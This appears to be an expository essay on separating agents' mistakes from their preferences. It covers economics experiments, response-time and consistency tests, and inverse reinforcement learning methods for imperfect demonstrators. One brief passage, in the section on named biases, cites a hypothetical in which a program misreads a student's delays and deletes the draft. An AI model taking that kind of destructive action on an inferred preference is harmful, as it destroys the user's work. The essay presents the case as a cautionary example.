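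In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people who break well-known rules of rational choice mean to do so. Under one of the six rules they studied, a person who picks an option from a set of three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed.

The 110 participants, mostly students, first decided whether to follow each rule or choose for themselves, with real money at stake. They accepted the rules about 85 per cent of the time. To check whether people would accept anything presented as a rule, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, which participants accepted only about 10 per cent of the time.

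Participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because they tempt people to break the rules. For example, someone might choose a 20 per cent chance of $10 over a 40 per cent chance of $6 when a 20 per cent chance of $7 is also available, but switch to the 40 per cent chance of $6 when the $7 lottery is removed. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't.

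Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. Participants could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing. Of the 468 violations, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent, gave up the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict as it was in 37 per cent. When their choices broke one of the opposite rules, they changed them only 20 per cent of the time and gave up the rule 35 per cent of the time. The researchers define a mistake as a violation that the person would not maintain after understanding the rule and the choices, so they count the 47 per cent as mistaken lottery choices.

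The result doesn't hold equally for all six rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and compared each rule with its opposite. People were clearly more willing to correct their choices to fit the real rule than its opposite in only two cases, the rule about losing an option and transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about losing an option in a new online experiment with 451 people. Participants who had accepted and broken the rule corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for its opposite. This confirms the effect, though it was much smaller than in the laboratory.

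The violations that people didn't correct are hard to interpret. A person who keeps breaking a rule after an explanation may reject the rule or may not have understood the explanation, and Bayle and colleagues consider both possibilities. Three of the four rules without a clear effect require people to think about mixtures of lotteries, which many find difficult. Some participants may also have been tired. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment that charged people $1 to choose for themselves, participants left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last.

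Corrections are ambiguous too. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes experiments of this kind as a sort of "education" or "preaching". The opposite rules guard against simple obedience, but an explanation might also persuade people to care more about consistency. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) show people their inconsistent answers to hypothetical questions and treat the reconsidered answers as a better measure of what they want. This is reasonable only if the procedure removes mistakes without creating new preferences.

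### Watching the agent learn

An agent may also discover its mistake without help. The earlier calculation assumed that a gardener with the false belief never learned from the poor display each spring. Suppose instead that such a gardener has a 20 per cent chance each spring of working out the truth, and then behaves like one who always knew it. After ten winters of cutting, the probability that the gardener wants the view is about 75 per cent instead of 29 per cent.

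An act looks like an error if the agent stops doing it with experience, and more like a preference if it persists. But an agent can learn only if it gets useful feedback, so errors can persist too. A commuter who always drives past the shop because they wrongly believe that road is quicker never finds out how long the other road takes. A gardener whose mistake leaves a plant without flowers might blame a late frost.

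Habit can also make an agent repeat an error it has already discovered. The commuter may know that the other road is quicker and still turn towards the shop without thinking. If roadworks close the turning for a week, a commuter with an errand at the shop will probably return to the old route when it reopens. A commuter who stays on the other road probably had no errand there and was acting on habit or a false belief.

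Fading can mislead as well, because tastes change. Suppose a diner orders oysters every Friday for a month and then stops. The diner may have realised they never liked oysters, or may have had enough of them for now. A long break would help tell these apart, since a diner who was only tired of oysters is more likely to order them again.

The early orders may have been experiments rather than errors. Like the film viewer who tries many genres, the diner may have accepted some disappointing meals to find out what they liked. An experimenting agent stops once it has its answer, and it usually tries several options and quickly drops the ones it dislikes. So a diner who ate oysters on four Fridays in a row without enjoying them probably wasn't experimenting, unless the first few plates were bad.

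### Timing the decision

People usually decide faster when one option is much better for them than the other. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, point out that a single choice doesn't show how strongly someone prefers what they chose, but that the time they took may. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) cites recent work that uses response times to study willingness to pay, the intensity of preferences and happiness.

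Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, use response times to separate preference from noise. Without response times, an observer who assumes nothing about the noise can't infer a preference even from exact choice frequencies. In one example, a person repeatedly chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. Their appetite for risk varies, and they take the certain payment 60 per cent of the time. Yet the gamble is worth slightly more to them on average, because they like it a lot when they feel bold and dislike it only moderately when they feel cautious. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise, as the Boltzmann model does when there are two options, would conclude that the person prefers the certain payment and gambles by mistake.

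Suppose a person chooses x with probability p and y with probability 1 − p. Let Fₓ(t) be the share of the x choices that the person makes within time t, and Fᵧ(t) the same for y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x is worth at least as much to the person as y, on average, if

Fᵧ(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × Fₓ(t) for every t

If the person chooses x at least as often as y within any time limit the observer picks, the average difference in value can't favour y. The proof relies on larger differences in value producing faster decisions, so the choices made within a given time limit are those in which the difference exceeded a certain size. Differences above any given size therefore favour x at least as often as y, and so their average can't favour y.

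Suppose a singer goes to rehearsal on 60 evenings out of 100, deciding in under two seconds on 15 of those evenings and on 5 of the 40 evenings at home. If decisions to rehearse also outnumber decisions to stay at home at every other time limit, the singer prefers rehearsing, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call staying at home a revealed error. If the singer instead makes 25 quick decisions to stay at home and 5 to rehearse, the method is inconclusive, because the singer may stay at home less often but for stronger reasons. The method is also inconclusive for the gamble, which is better than the wrong answer that comes from assuming symmetric noise.

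The observer needs many timed choices between the same two options, and the relation between value and speed has to be the same for both. Random delays do little harm if they are unrelated to the options. The method always recovers the correct preference when the noise is symmetric, and also for the drift-diffusion models that psychologists use, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. In the published version of *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) report that the method predicts choices very accurately.

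However, the method recovers the preference the person acts on, including the effects of any false beliefs. A gardener who wrongly expects more flowers and one who wants the view both value the cut at +1, so they should decide equally fast. The singer who finds rehearsals tedious and the one who enjoys them should also take equally long, because each values rehearsing at 2 more than staying at home. Response times can help show that an occasional act was an error, but not why a regular act appeals to the agent.

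A decision may also be slow because people need time to read the options and work out the consequences, not because the choice is close. In an online version of their experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that participants who changed their lotteries to fit the rule first clicked after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who gave up the rule. The faster group may have had a stronger preference, but participants who left the conflict unresolved took only 27 seconds, and some of them may just have wanted to move on.

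In chess, a player may take longer over a sacrifice because they have to calculate it. Zhang and colleagues, who trained the chess model Allie on 91 million online games, report that people usually think longer at critical positions. One version of Allie searched further in positions where it expected a person to think longer. On average, it played within 49 Elo points of its opponents' strength, across levels from beginner to expert. Against very strong players, it matched their strength much more closely than a version that searched equally far in every position. Thinking time therefore seems to be a useful sign of where players calculate.

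An analyst could apply this to the beginners who gave check with the queen, half of whom had overlooked that it could be captured. Suppose 60 per cent of those who saw the mate thought for more than ten seconds, but only 20 per cent of those who overlooked the capture did. Thinking for more than ten seconds would then raise the probability that a player meant to sacrifice the queen from 50 to 75 per cent. To measure these percentages, the analyst would need games in which the players' intentions were known. The test would be useless for grandmasters, who would see the mate almost at once.

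### Checking choices against one another

Economists can also test whether a set of choices could come from any stable preference. Suppose a shopper spends £10 a week on tea and coffee. In the first week, tea costs £2 a packet and coffee £1, and the shopper buys 4 packets of tea and 2 of coffee. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 2 packets of tea and 4 of coffee.

In the first week, the shopper could have bought the second week's basket for £8 and had money left over, so they seem to prefer the first week's basket, which has more tea. But in the second week, the first week's basket would also have cost £8, and the shopper chose the one with more coffee instead. If the shopper always wants more of both goods, no single ranking of the baskets fits both choices.

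With more purchases, a contradiction can run through a chain of baskets. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some stable preference for having more can explain a finite record of purchases exactly when the record contains no such contradiction. He later proposed an efficiency index to measure how serious the contradictions are. The observer treats a rejected basket as worse only if it cost less than some fraction, e, of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e, up to 1, at which every contradiction disappears. Each rejected basket here cost 80 per cent of the budget, so the index is 0.8. Roughly speaking, if the shopper had a single stable preference, they wasted up to a fifth of the money.

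A low score may come from noisy choices or from a change of aim. Both baskets were sensible if a friend who drinks only tea stayed for the first week and a friend who drinks only coffee stayed for the second. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's rules was to make the same choice every time, and 46 per cent of the people who accepted it broke it at least once. Bayle and colleagues suggest that a desire for variety may explain some of these violations.

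A high score can be easy to get. If prices had stayed the same and the shopper's budget in the second week had been £20, no second basket that used up the money could have contradicted the first. The test is informative only when each budget allows some baskets that the other doesn't.

Even a demanding test can't detect a mistake that the agent makes consistently. A shopper who wrongly believes that tea prevents colds may buy a lot of it and respond sensibly to every change in price. Their index will be 1, the same as for someone who just likes tea. A chess program that overrates its bishops could be equally consistent. Consistency therefore helps rule out random error, but not a false belief or a badly set value.

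### Listening to the agent think

Whether a move was a sacrifice depends on what the agent foresaw, which a record of its reasoning can show directly. If the beginner mutters "the knight takes, then my rook mates" before moving the queen, the analyst has little reason to doubt that the sacrifice was deliberate. Deep Blue's logs provided similar evidence about its disputed moves.

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) studied people playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which players must work out both the rules and the aim. A player who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or acting on a wrong belief, so the researchers asked paid participants to say everything that went through their minds and reminded them after about ten seconds of silence. The data cover 144 completed games by 64 people,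 with 136,876 actions.

The researchers distinguished wrong beliefs about the game from failed plans and from slips in execution. They counted a tentative guess as a wrong belief only if the player accepted it.

| Type of error | Number found | Later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about the game | 15 | 11 |
| Failed plan | 1,002 | 916 |
| Execution error | 136 | 134 |

One participant clicked just outside a button, saw that nothing happened and moved the pointer slightly. Without the recording, the first click might have looked like an experiment. Another participant believed that a shape had to enter a second shape before its length could change, but abandoned this belief after resizing the shape where it was.

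The recordings also show that players made some sacrifices on purpose. In 9.1 per cent of their actions, players were only gathering information, and in another 28.4 per cent they were both gathering information and pursuing a goal. An observer who assumed that players acted only to finish the level would have counted many of these actions as wasted moves.

The 1,002 failed plans may include reasonable gambles, because Liu and colleagues counted every attempt that didn't achieve the player's stated goal. The sample contains only completed games, which probably makes people look better at correcting themselves than they are. The number of wrong beliefs may be low partly because players left some beliefs unsaid. The researchers found evidence that a player had understood a rule in only 78 per cent of the cases they checked. They counted 593 wrong beliefs in 119 successful games by language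 models, and suggest that the number is high partly because the models' written reasoning makes their beliefs easier to see.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the labelling, and the researchers checked samples by hand. They agreed with 97 of 100 labels for when a player first understood a rule, and with all 30 they checked for the purpose of an action. But 30 is a small sample. If one label in ten were wrong, about 4 per cent of such samples would still contain no wrong labels. The researchers give no comparable figure for the error labels, which matter most for telling a slip from a bad plan.

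Explaining a choice during the task has an advantage over explaining it later, because the player doesn't yet know how things will turn out. In hindsight, a clerk who has become a successful carpenter may sincerely remember a lucky blunder as a plan. But people speaking during the task can still leave things out, misunderstand their motives or lie, and having to talk may change how they play. An observer who relies on a report has to assume the agent knows its reasons and is willing to give them.

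### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The table assumes that the observer has already thought of the true explanation.

| Evidence | What it can separate | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the gain | A plan from a blunder that the agent can't turn to its advantage | A sacrifice from a liking for the act |
| The agent undoes the act | A slip from an intended act | A mistake from a sound plan that new information has overtaken |
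| Correction | A false belief from a preference, if the agent accepts the correction | A preference from a failure to understand the correction |
| Repetition with learning | A false belief from a stable preference, if the feedback is clear | An error from an experiment or a passing taste |
| Response time | Occasional errors from the agent's usual preference | A false belief from a preference, or an investment from enjoyment |
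| Consistency | Noisy choice from a stable aim | A stable aim from a stable mistake, or noise from a changing aim |
| Reports and records of reasoning | A cost the agent foresaw from one it overlooked, and a wrong belief from a slip | An accurate report from a sincere but mistaken one, or from a lie |

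## Which inference methods allow for mistakes, and at what price?

An observer who can't time an agent's decisions, correct its beliefs or ask for its reasons has to allow for mistakes in the inference. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have built several methods that do this, all of which drop the assumption that an agent errs only at random. But as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies, these methods need another assumption in its place, and that assumption determines which losses count as errors.

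Suppose a cyclist in a week-long race drops out of the leading group twenty kilometres from the end of a stage and loses three minutes. The rider is waiting to help the team leader, who has a puncture further back but could still win the whole race. The team shares its prize money, so the rider expects to gain more from the leader's victory than from a good place in the stage. This is a sacrifice, but the observer knows nothing about teams and assumes that each rider wants to finish every stage as early as possible.

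### Biases with a name

The most direct approach is to give the observer a list of known faults. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers agents that may have false beliefs or discount the future hyperbolically. The observer starts by treating all tastes, beliefs, levels of impatience and levels of noise within fixed limits as equally likely, then calculates which combinations best explain the agent's route.

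The agents walk through a small town to find somewhere to eat. One sets off on the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. If it had wanted doughnuts all along, it could have gone to another branch of the shop nearer its starting point. Under the model, either the agent's choices are very noisy or it set out for the café without foreseeing the temptation. In the second case, it must prefer the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

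A second agent takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. The model can recognise this as a sacrifice, because the agent accepts extra walking to make sure it reaches the café. But if the town's noodle shop is closed, the agent may have been heading there without knowing it was closed, and the same walk would then be an error.

In another test, an agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, while a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The 0.59 is not much better than even odds, and it rises if the observer expects less noise from the start, so the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

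An observer with this list would probably decide that the cyclist wanted to place well but gave in to the temptation to rest. The observer would mistake the sacrifice for a lapse of will because the list includes a plausible weakness but not the goal of helping a team.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which assuming the wrong bias does more harm. A student who expects a paper to take two weeks starts it a month before the deadline and still finishes late, having underestimated the work. An observer that can explain the delay only by hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A program acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

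### False beliefs about how the world works

An agent can also choose well given its beliefs and still fail, because it is wrong about what its actions do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for estimating such beliefs. The observer first watches a person do tasks whose rewards it already knows. It looks for the beliefs about cause and effect that would make a Boltzmann-rational agent most likely to act as the person did. It then assumes that the person has the same beliefs in new tasks, and uses them to infer what the person wants there.

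If an observer has only seen someone try to reach one known target, it can explain anything they do by supposing they think every action leads straight there. This explanation is much harder to sustain with several known targets, because the same beliefs have to fit the person's behaviour towards all of them.

In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of agents with false beliefs. It succeeded when the researchers gave it beliefs they had first estimated from known tasks. A method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

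The researchers then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A program used this estimate to help them. It worked out where each command would have taken the craft in the slower game, then gave the command that would take it there in the real one. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the game carried out their intended actions, and the average rose from 2.75 without help to 5.25 with it.

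The improvement shows the estimate was useful, but not that the players held the false belief. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the true rules but plan with simpler ones because they can't think fast enough to use the true ones. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might have made the game easier for anyone.

To apply this method to the cyclist, the observer would need stages in which it knew the rider's aim. Suppose it used time trials, which the rider rode alone and paced well. It would conclude that the rider understood racing perfectly, and would have to attribute the three lost minutes to a strange new preference, such as a dislike of riding with others. If it let the rider's beliefs change between races, it could instead infer that the rider had miscounted the kilometres.

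### Agents that stop thinking too soon

Even an agent with accurate beliefs may not plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models such an agent. Like the agent in Alanqary and colleagues' later model, it plans in stages and faces the same maze of keys and gems. A random search budget limits how many situations it can examine before each stage. The budget averages 38 situations with the settings in the main tests.

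The observer simulates many of these planners for each possible goal and gives more weight to those whose moves match what the agent does. It needs to plan further only when a simulated plan runs out. In the maze, this method took 0.86 seconds per step on average, compared with 154 seconds for standard Bayesian IRL, which calculates the best action in every situation in advance.

After three-quarters of each journey, the limited-search model identified the right gem out of three 74 per cent of the time. Standard Bayesian IRL was right 33 per cent of the time, no better than chance, mainly because the maze was too large for it to finish its calculations. When the researchers gave it the journeys beforehand, so that it could focus its calculations on the relevant situations, it reached 80 per cent. The limited-search model's advantage on these simulated journeys was therefore that it needed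 much less computation, not that it was more accurate. However, it matched people's judgments much better than standard Bayesian IRL on a separate set that included failures and backtracking.

The model also worked fairly well on the movements of five real people, finding the right goal 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in the task with lettered blocks. It was less reliable when the agent judged its progress more crudely than the observer assumed, which reduced accuracy in the block task from 87 to 43 per cent.

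In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) let the observer learn how much agents search. The observer has to consider every possible amount of search, which would normally take a lot of computation. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using search methods that improve an answer step by step, so a single 100-step run also produces the answers an agent would have reached after 1, 2 or 50 steps.

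The first experiment simulated five agents whose budgets let them look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits. The method correctly predicted the next move 44 per cent of the time and recovered the five budgets almost perfectly. A Boltzmann model was correct 20 per cent of the time and assigned similar noise levels to all five agents. These were ideal conditions for the method, because the agents worked exactly as it assumed.

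Chess was a harder case. The researchers trained a network on about 6 million human moves, then estimated search budgets from about 75,000 moves that came with information about the players and time limits. The table shows how often each version predicted the move a person played. In the third row, they fitted the balance between habit and search to players' ratings, and in the last row they fitted the search budget to ratings.

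| Model of the player | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Imitation without search | 42.06% |
| The same search budget for everyone | 43.64% |
| The same budget, but a varying balance between habit and search | 43.77% |
| A varying search budget | 44.17% |

The gain from varying the budget is small, but the estimates make sense because they rise with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. Search had made Maia worse at predicting human moves, but it helped here, possibly because this search stays close to the moves people usually play.

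Such budgets could help determine whether a player saw the point of a sacrifice, which Maia leaves open. Suppose that a queen sacrifice looks good only after a search of 500 positions, and that players at some level search that far on 4 per cent of their moves. If they always play the sacrifice when they search that far, and play it by oversight 1 per cent of the time when they don't, about 81 per cent of these sacrifices are deliberate. But the budget counts positions in a computer's search, and a person who recognises a familiar pattern may see the idea with hardly any search.

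The chess experiment also assumed that the players wanted to win. It shows that the method can estimate effort under that assumption, but not that it can tell limited effort from an unusual goal. An observer who applied the method to the cyclist might conclude that the rider had failed to plan for the last 20 kilometres and had run out of strength.

### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues asked whether an observer could learn from data how the agent plans, instead of choosing which fault to assume. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Once the network has learned to plan as the agent does, the observer can adjust the reward function until the network's policy matches the agent's behaviour.

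The network could still learn to pursue the opposite of the agent's goal badly, so the observer needs two assumptions. The first is that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. The second is either that the observer knows the agent's rewards in some tasks and can use them to train the network, or that the agent is close to optimal, in which case the observer keeps the network's planning close to optimal too.

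The researchers tested both versions on simulated agents that were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. The researchers concluded in 2019 that observers would need a compromise between assuming known biases and learning from data for the foreseeable future. Better networks can reduce the loss of accuracy, but they can't guarantee that an agent plans the same way in every task. The cyclist may plan quite differently when riding a stage alone than when protecting a leader.

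The more recent *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate network for each possible goal to imitate agents pursuing it, without trying to recover rewards. To infer a new agent's goal, it compares the agent's actions with what each network would have done and chooses the goal with the closest match.

For example, a person walking east might be going to a grocery store in the north-east or to work in the south-east, since east is a sensible start towards both. But if this person always goes to the store through a park to the north, somebody who has watched earlier walks can tell that the person is going to work.

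The researchers tested this idea in a small grid with two goals. After seeing 20 to 40 per cent of each route, their method always identified the right goal. A rival method that learned its own routes by reinforcement learning scored between about 0.3 and 0.5 on the F1 measure, where 1 is perfect. A harder test had six possible goals, and the agents made pointless turns before every move. With 30 per cent of the route visible, simple imitation scored 0.84 and the rival 0.57. When agents took the shortest path without such quirks, the rival often did better than simple imitation.

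The route through the park is no longer than the alternative, so the walker's habit isn't an error. Elhadad and colleagues call it a bias, but it could equally be a taste for parks, and their method works the same either way. Given examples labelled that way, the method could learn to recognise a cyclist who waits for a leader. Without them, it would match the cyclist to the nearest goal on its list, and the result wouldn't show whether the lost minutes were a sacrifice or a mistake.

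### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

An observer who allows for mistakes can learn more from an irrational agent than from a perfectly rational one. *Human irrationality* gives the example of an agent that can pass a dangerous hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational agent stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards from its behaviour. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can infer which one that is.

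For example, suppose one reward is worth 4, the other is worth 1, falling into the hole is worth −10, and staying away is worth 0. The real chance of falling is 50 per cent, but the optimist thinks it is 10 per cent. The optimist values an attempt at the larger reward at 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 and an attempt at the smaller one at −0.1, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell from a single attempt which reward is larger. A rational agent would never attempt the larger reward, because the attempt is really worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3.

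An observer that thinks the optimist knows the real risk will draw a much worse conclusion, and would do better to learn nothing from the choice. It will infer that the reward is worth more than 10, because a smaller reward wouldn't justify an even chance of losing 10. It mistakes the optimist's error about the risk for a deliberate sacrifice made for a very large reward.

Uncertainty can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make one-off choices between two options without knowing all the facts, and whose preferences are about which kind of mistake is worse. For example, a fruit grower deciding whether to light heaters against frost, who considers frost damage four times as bad as wasted fuel, should light them whenever the chance of frost exceeds 20 per cent. Sensible growers all act alike when the forecast is certain,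 but when it is 30 per cent, their choices depend on how bad they consider frost damage relative to wasted fuel.

The study proves that preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, and that uncertain decisions can reveal them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally. But it considers only single yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't cover a sacrifice whose gain depends on a series of later choices.

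### A declared limit on the loss

The methods so far all require a theory of how the agent goes wrong, or examples of its mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a limit, ε, on how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. Somebody declares this limit for each demonstrator (a person or program whose behaviour the observer records). The observer keeps every reward function under which no demonstrator exceeds its limit.

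Let d(s,a) be the share of time a demonstrator spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each share by the reward r(s,a) and adding up the results gives the demonstrator's average reward, written r·d. A reward function fits demonstrator k if

(largest possible r·d) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ

The first term is the average reward of the best behaviour available under r. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1 over all states and actions, because otherwise the observer could satisfy any limit by making every reward tiny. With several demonstrators, the observer keeps only the reward functions that fit all of them. Kim and colleagues show that these conditions are equivalent to linear inequalities, so the observer can find suitable rewards by linear programming, a standard and fairly fast technique.

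The condition limits the total reward lost to slips, false beliefs and poor plans, without distinguishing among them. It can also accommodate a sound sacrifice. If the reward function includes the team's prize, waiting is part of the cyclist's best plan and doesn't count toward the limit.

Each new demonstrator can only remove reward functions from the set. It removes at least one if and only if its declared limit is smaller than its largest shortfall under any reward function still in the set. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that an agent improves with time, which also limits its losses, but over the course of learning rather than by a number fixed in advance.

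### When the right goal can be recovered

Kim and colleagues' guarantees require that none of the limits exclude a reward function the observer is trying to recover. The researchers measure the remaining error as the furthest the ideal behaviour, d*, could fall short of optimal under any reward function still in the set, which they call the gap. If the gap is 0, d* is optimal under every remaining reward function.

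Their first guarantee is useful when some demonstrator, or some weighted average of demonstrators, is close to ideal:

gap ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

The expression ‖d − d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two behaviours over all states and actions. If a demonstrator spends 2 per cent of its time on one wrong action instead of the right one, the sum is 0.04. With a declared limit of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.05.

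The second guarantee doesn't need a demonstrator anywhere near the ideal. It considers every misleading reward function, meaning one under which the ideal behaviour falls short by more than some small amount δ. For each of these, there must be a demonstrator and a correct reward function that meet two conditions:

- Under the correct reward function, the demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of its declared limit.
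- Replacing the correct reward function with the misleading one favours the ideal behaviour over the demonstrator.

The demonstrator would then exceed its limit under the misleading reward function, so the observer rejects that function. If the observer can reject every misleading reward function this way, the gap is at most δ. A group of poor demonstrators can therefore reveal the right goal if they fail in sufficiently different ways and their limits are nearly exact.

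The researchers tested this in a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew a single shortcut. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the ideal behaviour's shortfall under the reward inferred by the new method fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, which finds the reward that makes all the demonstrations most probable under a model of noisy choice, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In another version, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, so the twentieth knew them all. The shortfall then reached 0.002 with the new method and 0.330 with maximum entropy.

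Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required five tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly and called the others incorrectly. When trained on demonstrations from all five, the model ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

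### How a crowd can outvote the right answer

Kim and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy methods can stay wrong even when the new method's error is arbitrarily small. Suppose the first of two actions is right. One good demonstrator takes it 99 per cent of the time and has a limit of 0.01. Many bad demonstrators always take the second action and have a limit of 1, which allows any behaviour.

The bad demonstrators don't affect the new method. Because of the good one, the second action can be worth at most about 0.01 more than the first. A maximum-entropy method must find a single reward that makes everyone's behaviour probable. If it assigns β = 10 to the good demonstrator and β = 1 to the bad ones, 27 bad demonstrators are enough to make the second action seem better by at least 0.5, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. Lowering β to 0.01 for the bad demonstrators only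 raises the number needed to about 2,000.

The maximum-entropy model assumes that even a poor demonstrator is slightly more likely to choose the better action. If thousands of people act on a shared false belief, the model therefore treats their matching choices as strong evidence of what they want.

Ranking methods learn from statements that one demonstration is better than another. T-REX, introduced in 2019, uses such statements to estimate a reward function that may lead to better behaviour than any of the demonstrations. The probability that demonstration i ranks above demonstration j is

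P(i above j) = exp(r·dᵢ)/(exp(r·dᵢ) + exp(r·dⱼ))

Kim and colleagues' second construction has three actions, and the first is again right. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two take the second action 95 per cent of the time and the first otherwise, and a fourth always takes the third action. The observer learns only that each of the first three demonstrators is better than the fourth. Two of those three comparisons mainly favour the second action, so the ranking method gives that action all the reward. The new method gets the answer right because the first demonstrator has a limit of 0.

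This construction is a less convincing criticism of ranking than the first is of maximum entropy. The new method's limits specify that the first demonstrator is perfect, but the rankings leave out that it is better than the second and third. With those two comparisons added, the ranking method would give all the reward to the first action. A separate weakness of ranking is that it can't use demonstrators who are equally good overall but skilled at different things.

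### A limit that is too tight

A declared limit can exclude the agent's real goal if a sacrifice goes wrong. Suppose the cyclist's leader is, unknown to the rider, already too far behind to win. By the rider's own objective, riding on is worth 0.8 and waiting 0.2, so each wait loses 0.6. The rider waits on 9 out of 10 such occasions, which makes the average loss 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. These waits are errors, but they are also real sacrifices, because the rider knowingly gives up a good place for the leader's sake.

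An observer who knows that the rider is a professional might declare a limit of 0.1. Let x be the value of riding on and 1 − x the value of waiting. If x is above one half, the condition is 0.9 × (2x − 1) ≤ 0.1, so x can be at most 0.556, which rules out the true value. The observer then adds a teammate who has the same aims, rides on 95 per cent of the time and also has a limit of 0.1. The table shows which values of x remain.

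| Limit declared for the rider | Rider alone | Rider and teammate | Includes the true value, 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.556 | 0.447 to 0.556 | No |
| 0.54 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.447 to 0.8 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.447 to 1 | Yes |

With the tight limit, the observer concludes that the two riders hardly care whether they wait or ride on. More teammates could narrow the range further but could never restore the true value, 0.8. A looser limit keeps 0.8 in the range but gives a less precise answer.

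The observer gets no warning if the limit is wrong, because some reward function always fits. One that values everything equally makes every behaviour optimal, so it satisfies any set of limits and the set of candidate reward functions is never empty. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the results perform. This makes sense for an engineer who can test a robot on the task, but an observer trying to explain why the cyclist waited may have no such test.

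A sound sacrifice can cause the same problem if the observer's model ends with today's stage and so leaves out the leader's later victory. If the loss exceeds the limit, the observer can explain the waiting only by assuming that the rider enjoys it.

### What each method assumes

The table compares the methods by what they rely on and how they are most likely to go wrong.

| Method | Assumption about errors | Data needed | Characteristic failure |
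|---|---|---|---|
| Named biases (Evans and colleagues) | The agent's faults are on the observer's list | A few acts, and a prior for each fault | Blames a listed fault for an unlisted goal |
| False beliefs (Reddy and colleagues) | The agent chooses well by its own beliefs | Several tasks with known rewards | Takes a planning shortcut for a false belief |
| Limited search (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | The agent plans a little way, acts and plans again | A list of goals and a model of the environment | Misreads a sacrifice that needs a deeper search |
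| Search budgets (Jacob and colleagues) | Agents search in the same way but for different lengths of time | Many acts by agents with a shared goal | Takes an unusual aim for a lack of effort |
| Learned planner (Shah and colleagues) | The agent plans in the same way in similar tasks | Many tasks, with some known rewards or nearly optimal behaviour | Plans inaccurately, or carries old habits over to a new kind of task |
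| Imitation for each goal (Elhadad and colleagues) | The agent behaves like earlier agents with the same goal | Labelled examples for every goal | Assigns an unlisted goal to the nearest listed one |
| Maximum entropy | Even poor demonstrators lean towards better actions | Demonstrations and a noise level for each demonstrator | Takes a common mistake for a shared goal |
| Ranking | Better demonstrations usually rank higher | Comparisons between demonstrations | Rewards what most of the higher-ranked demonstrations have in common |
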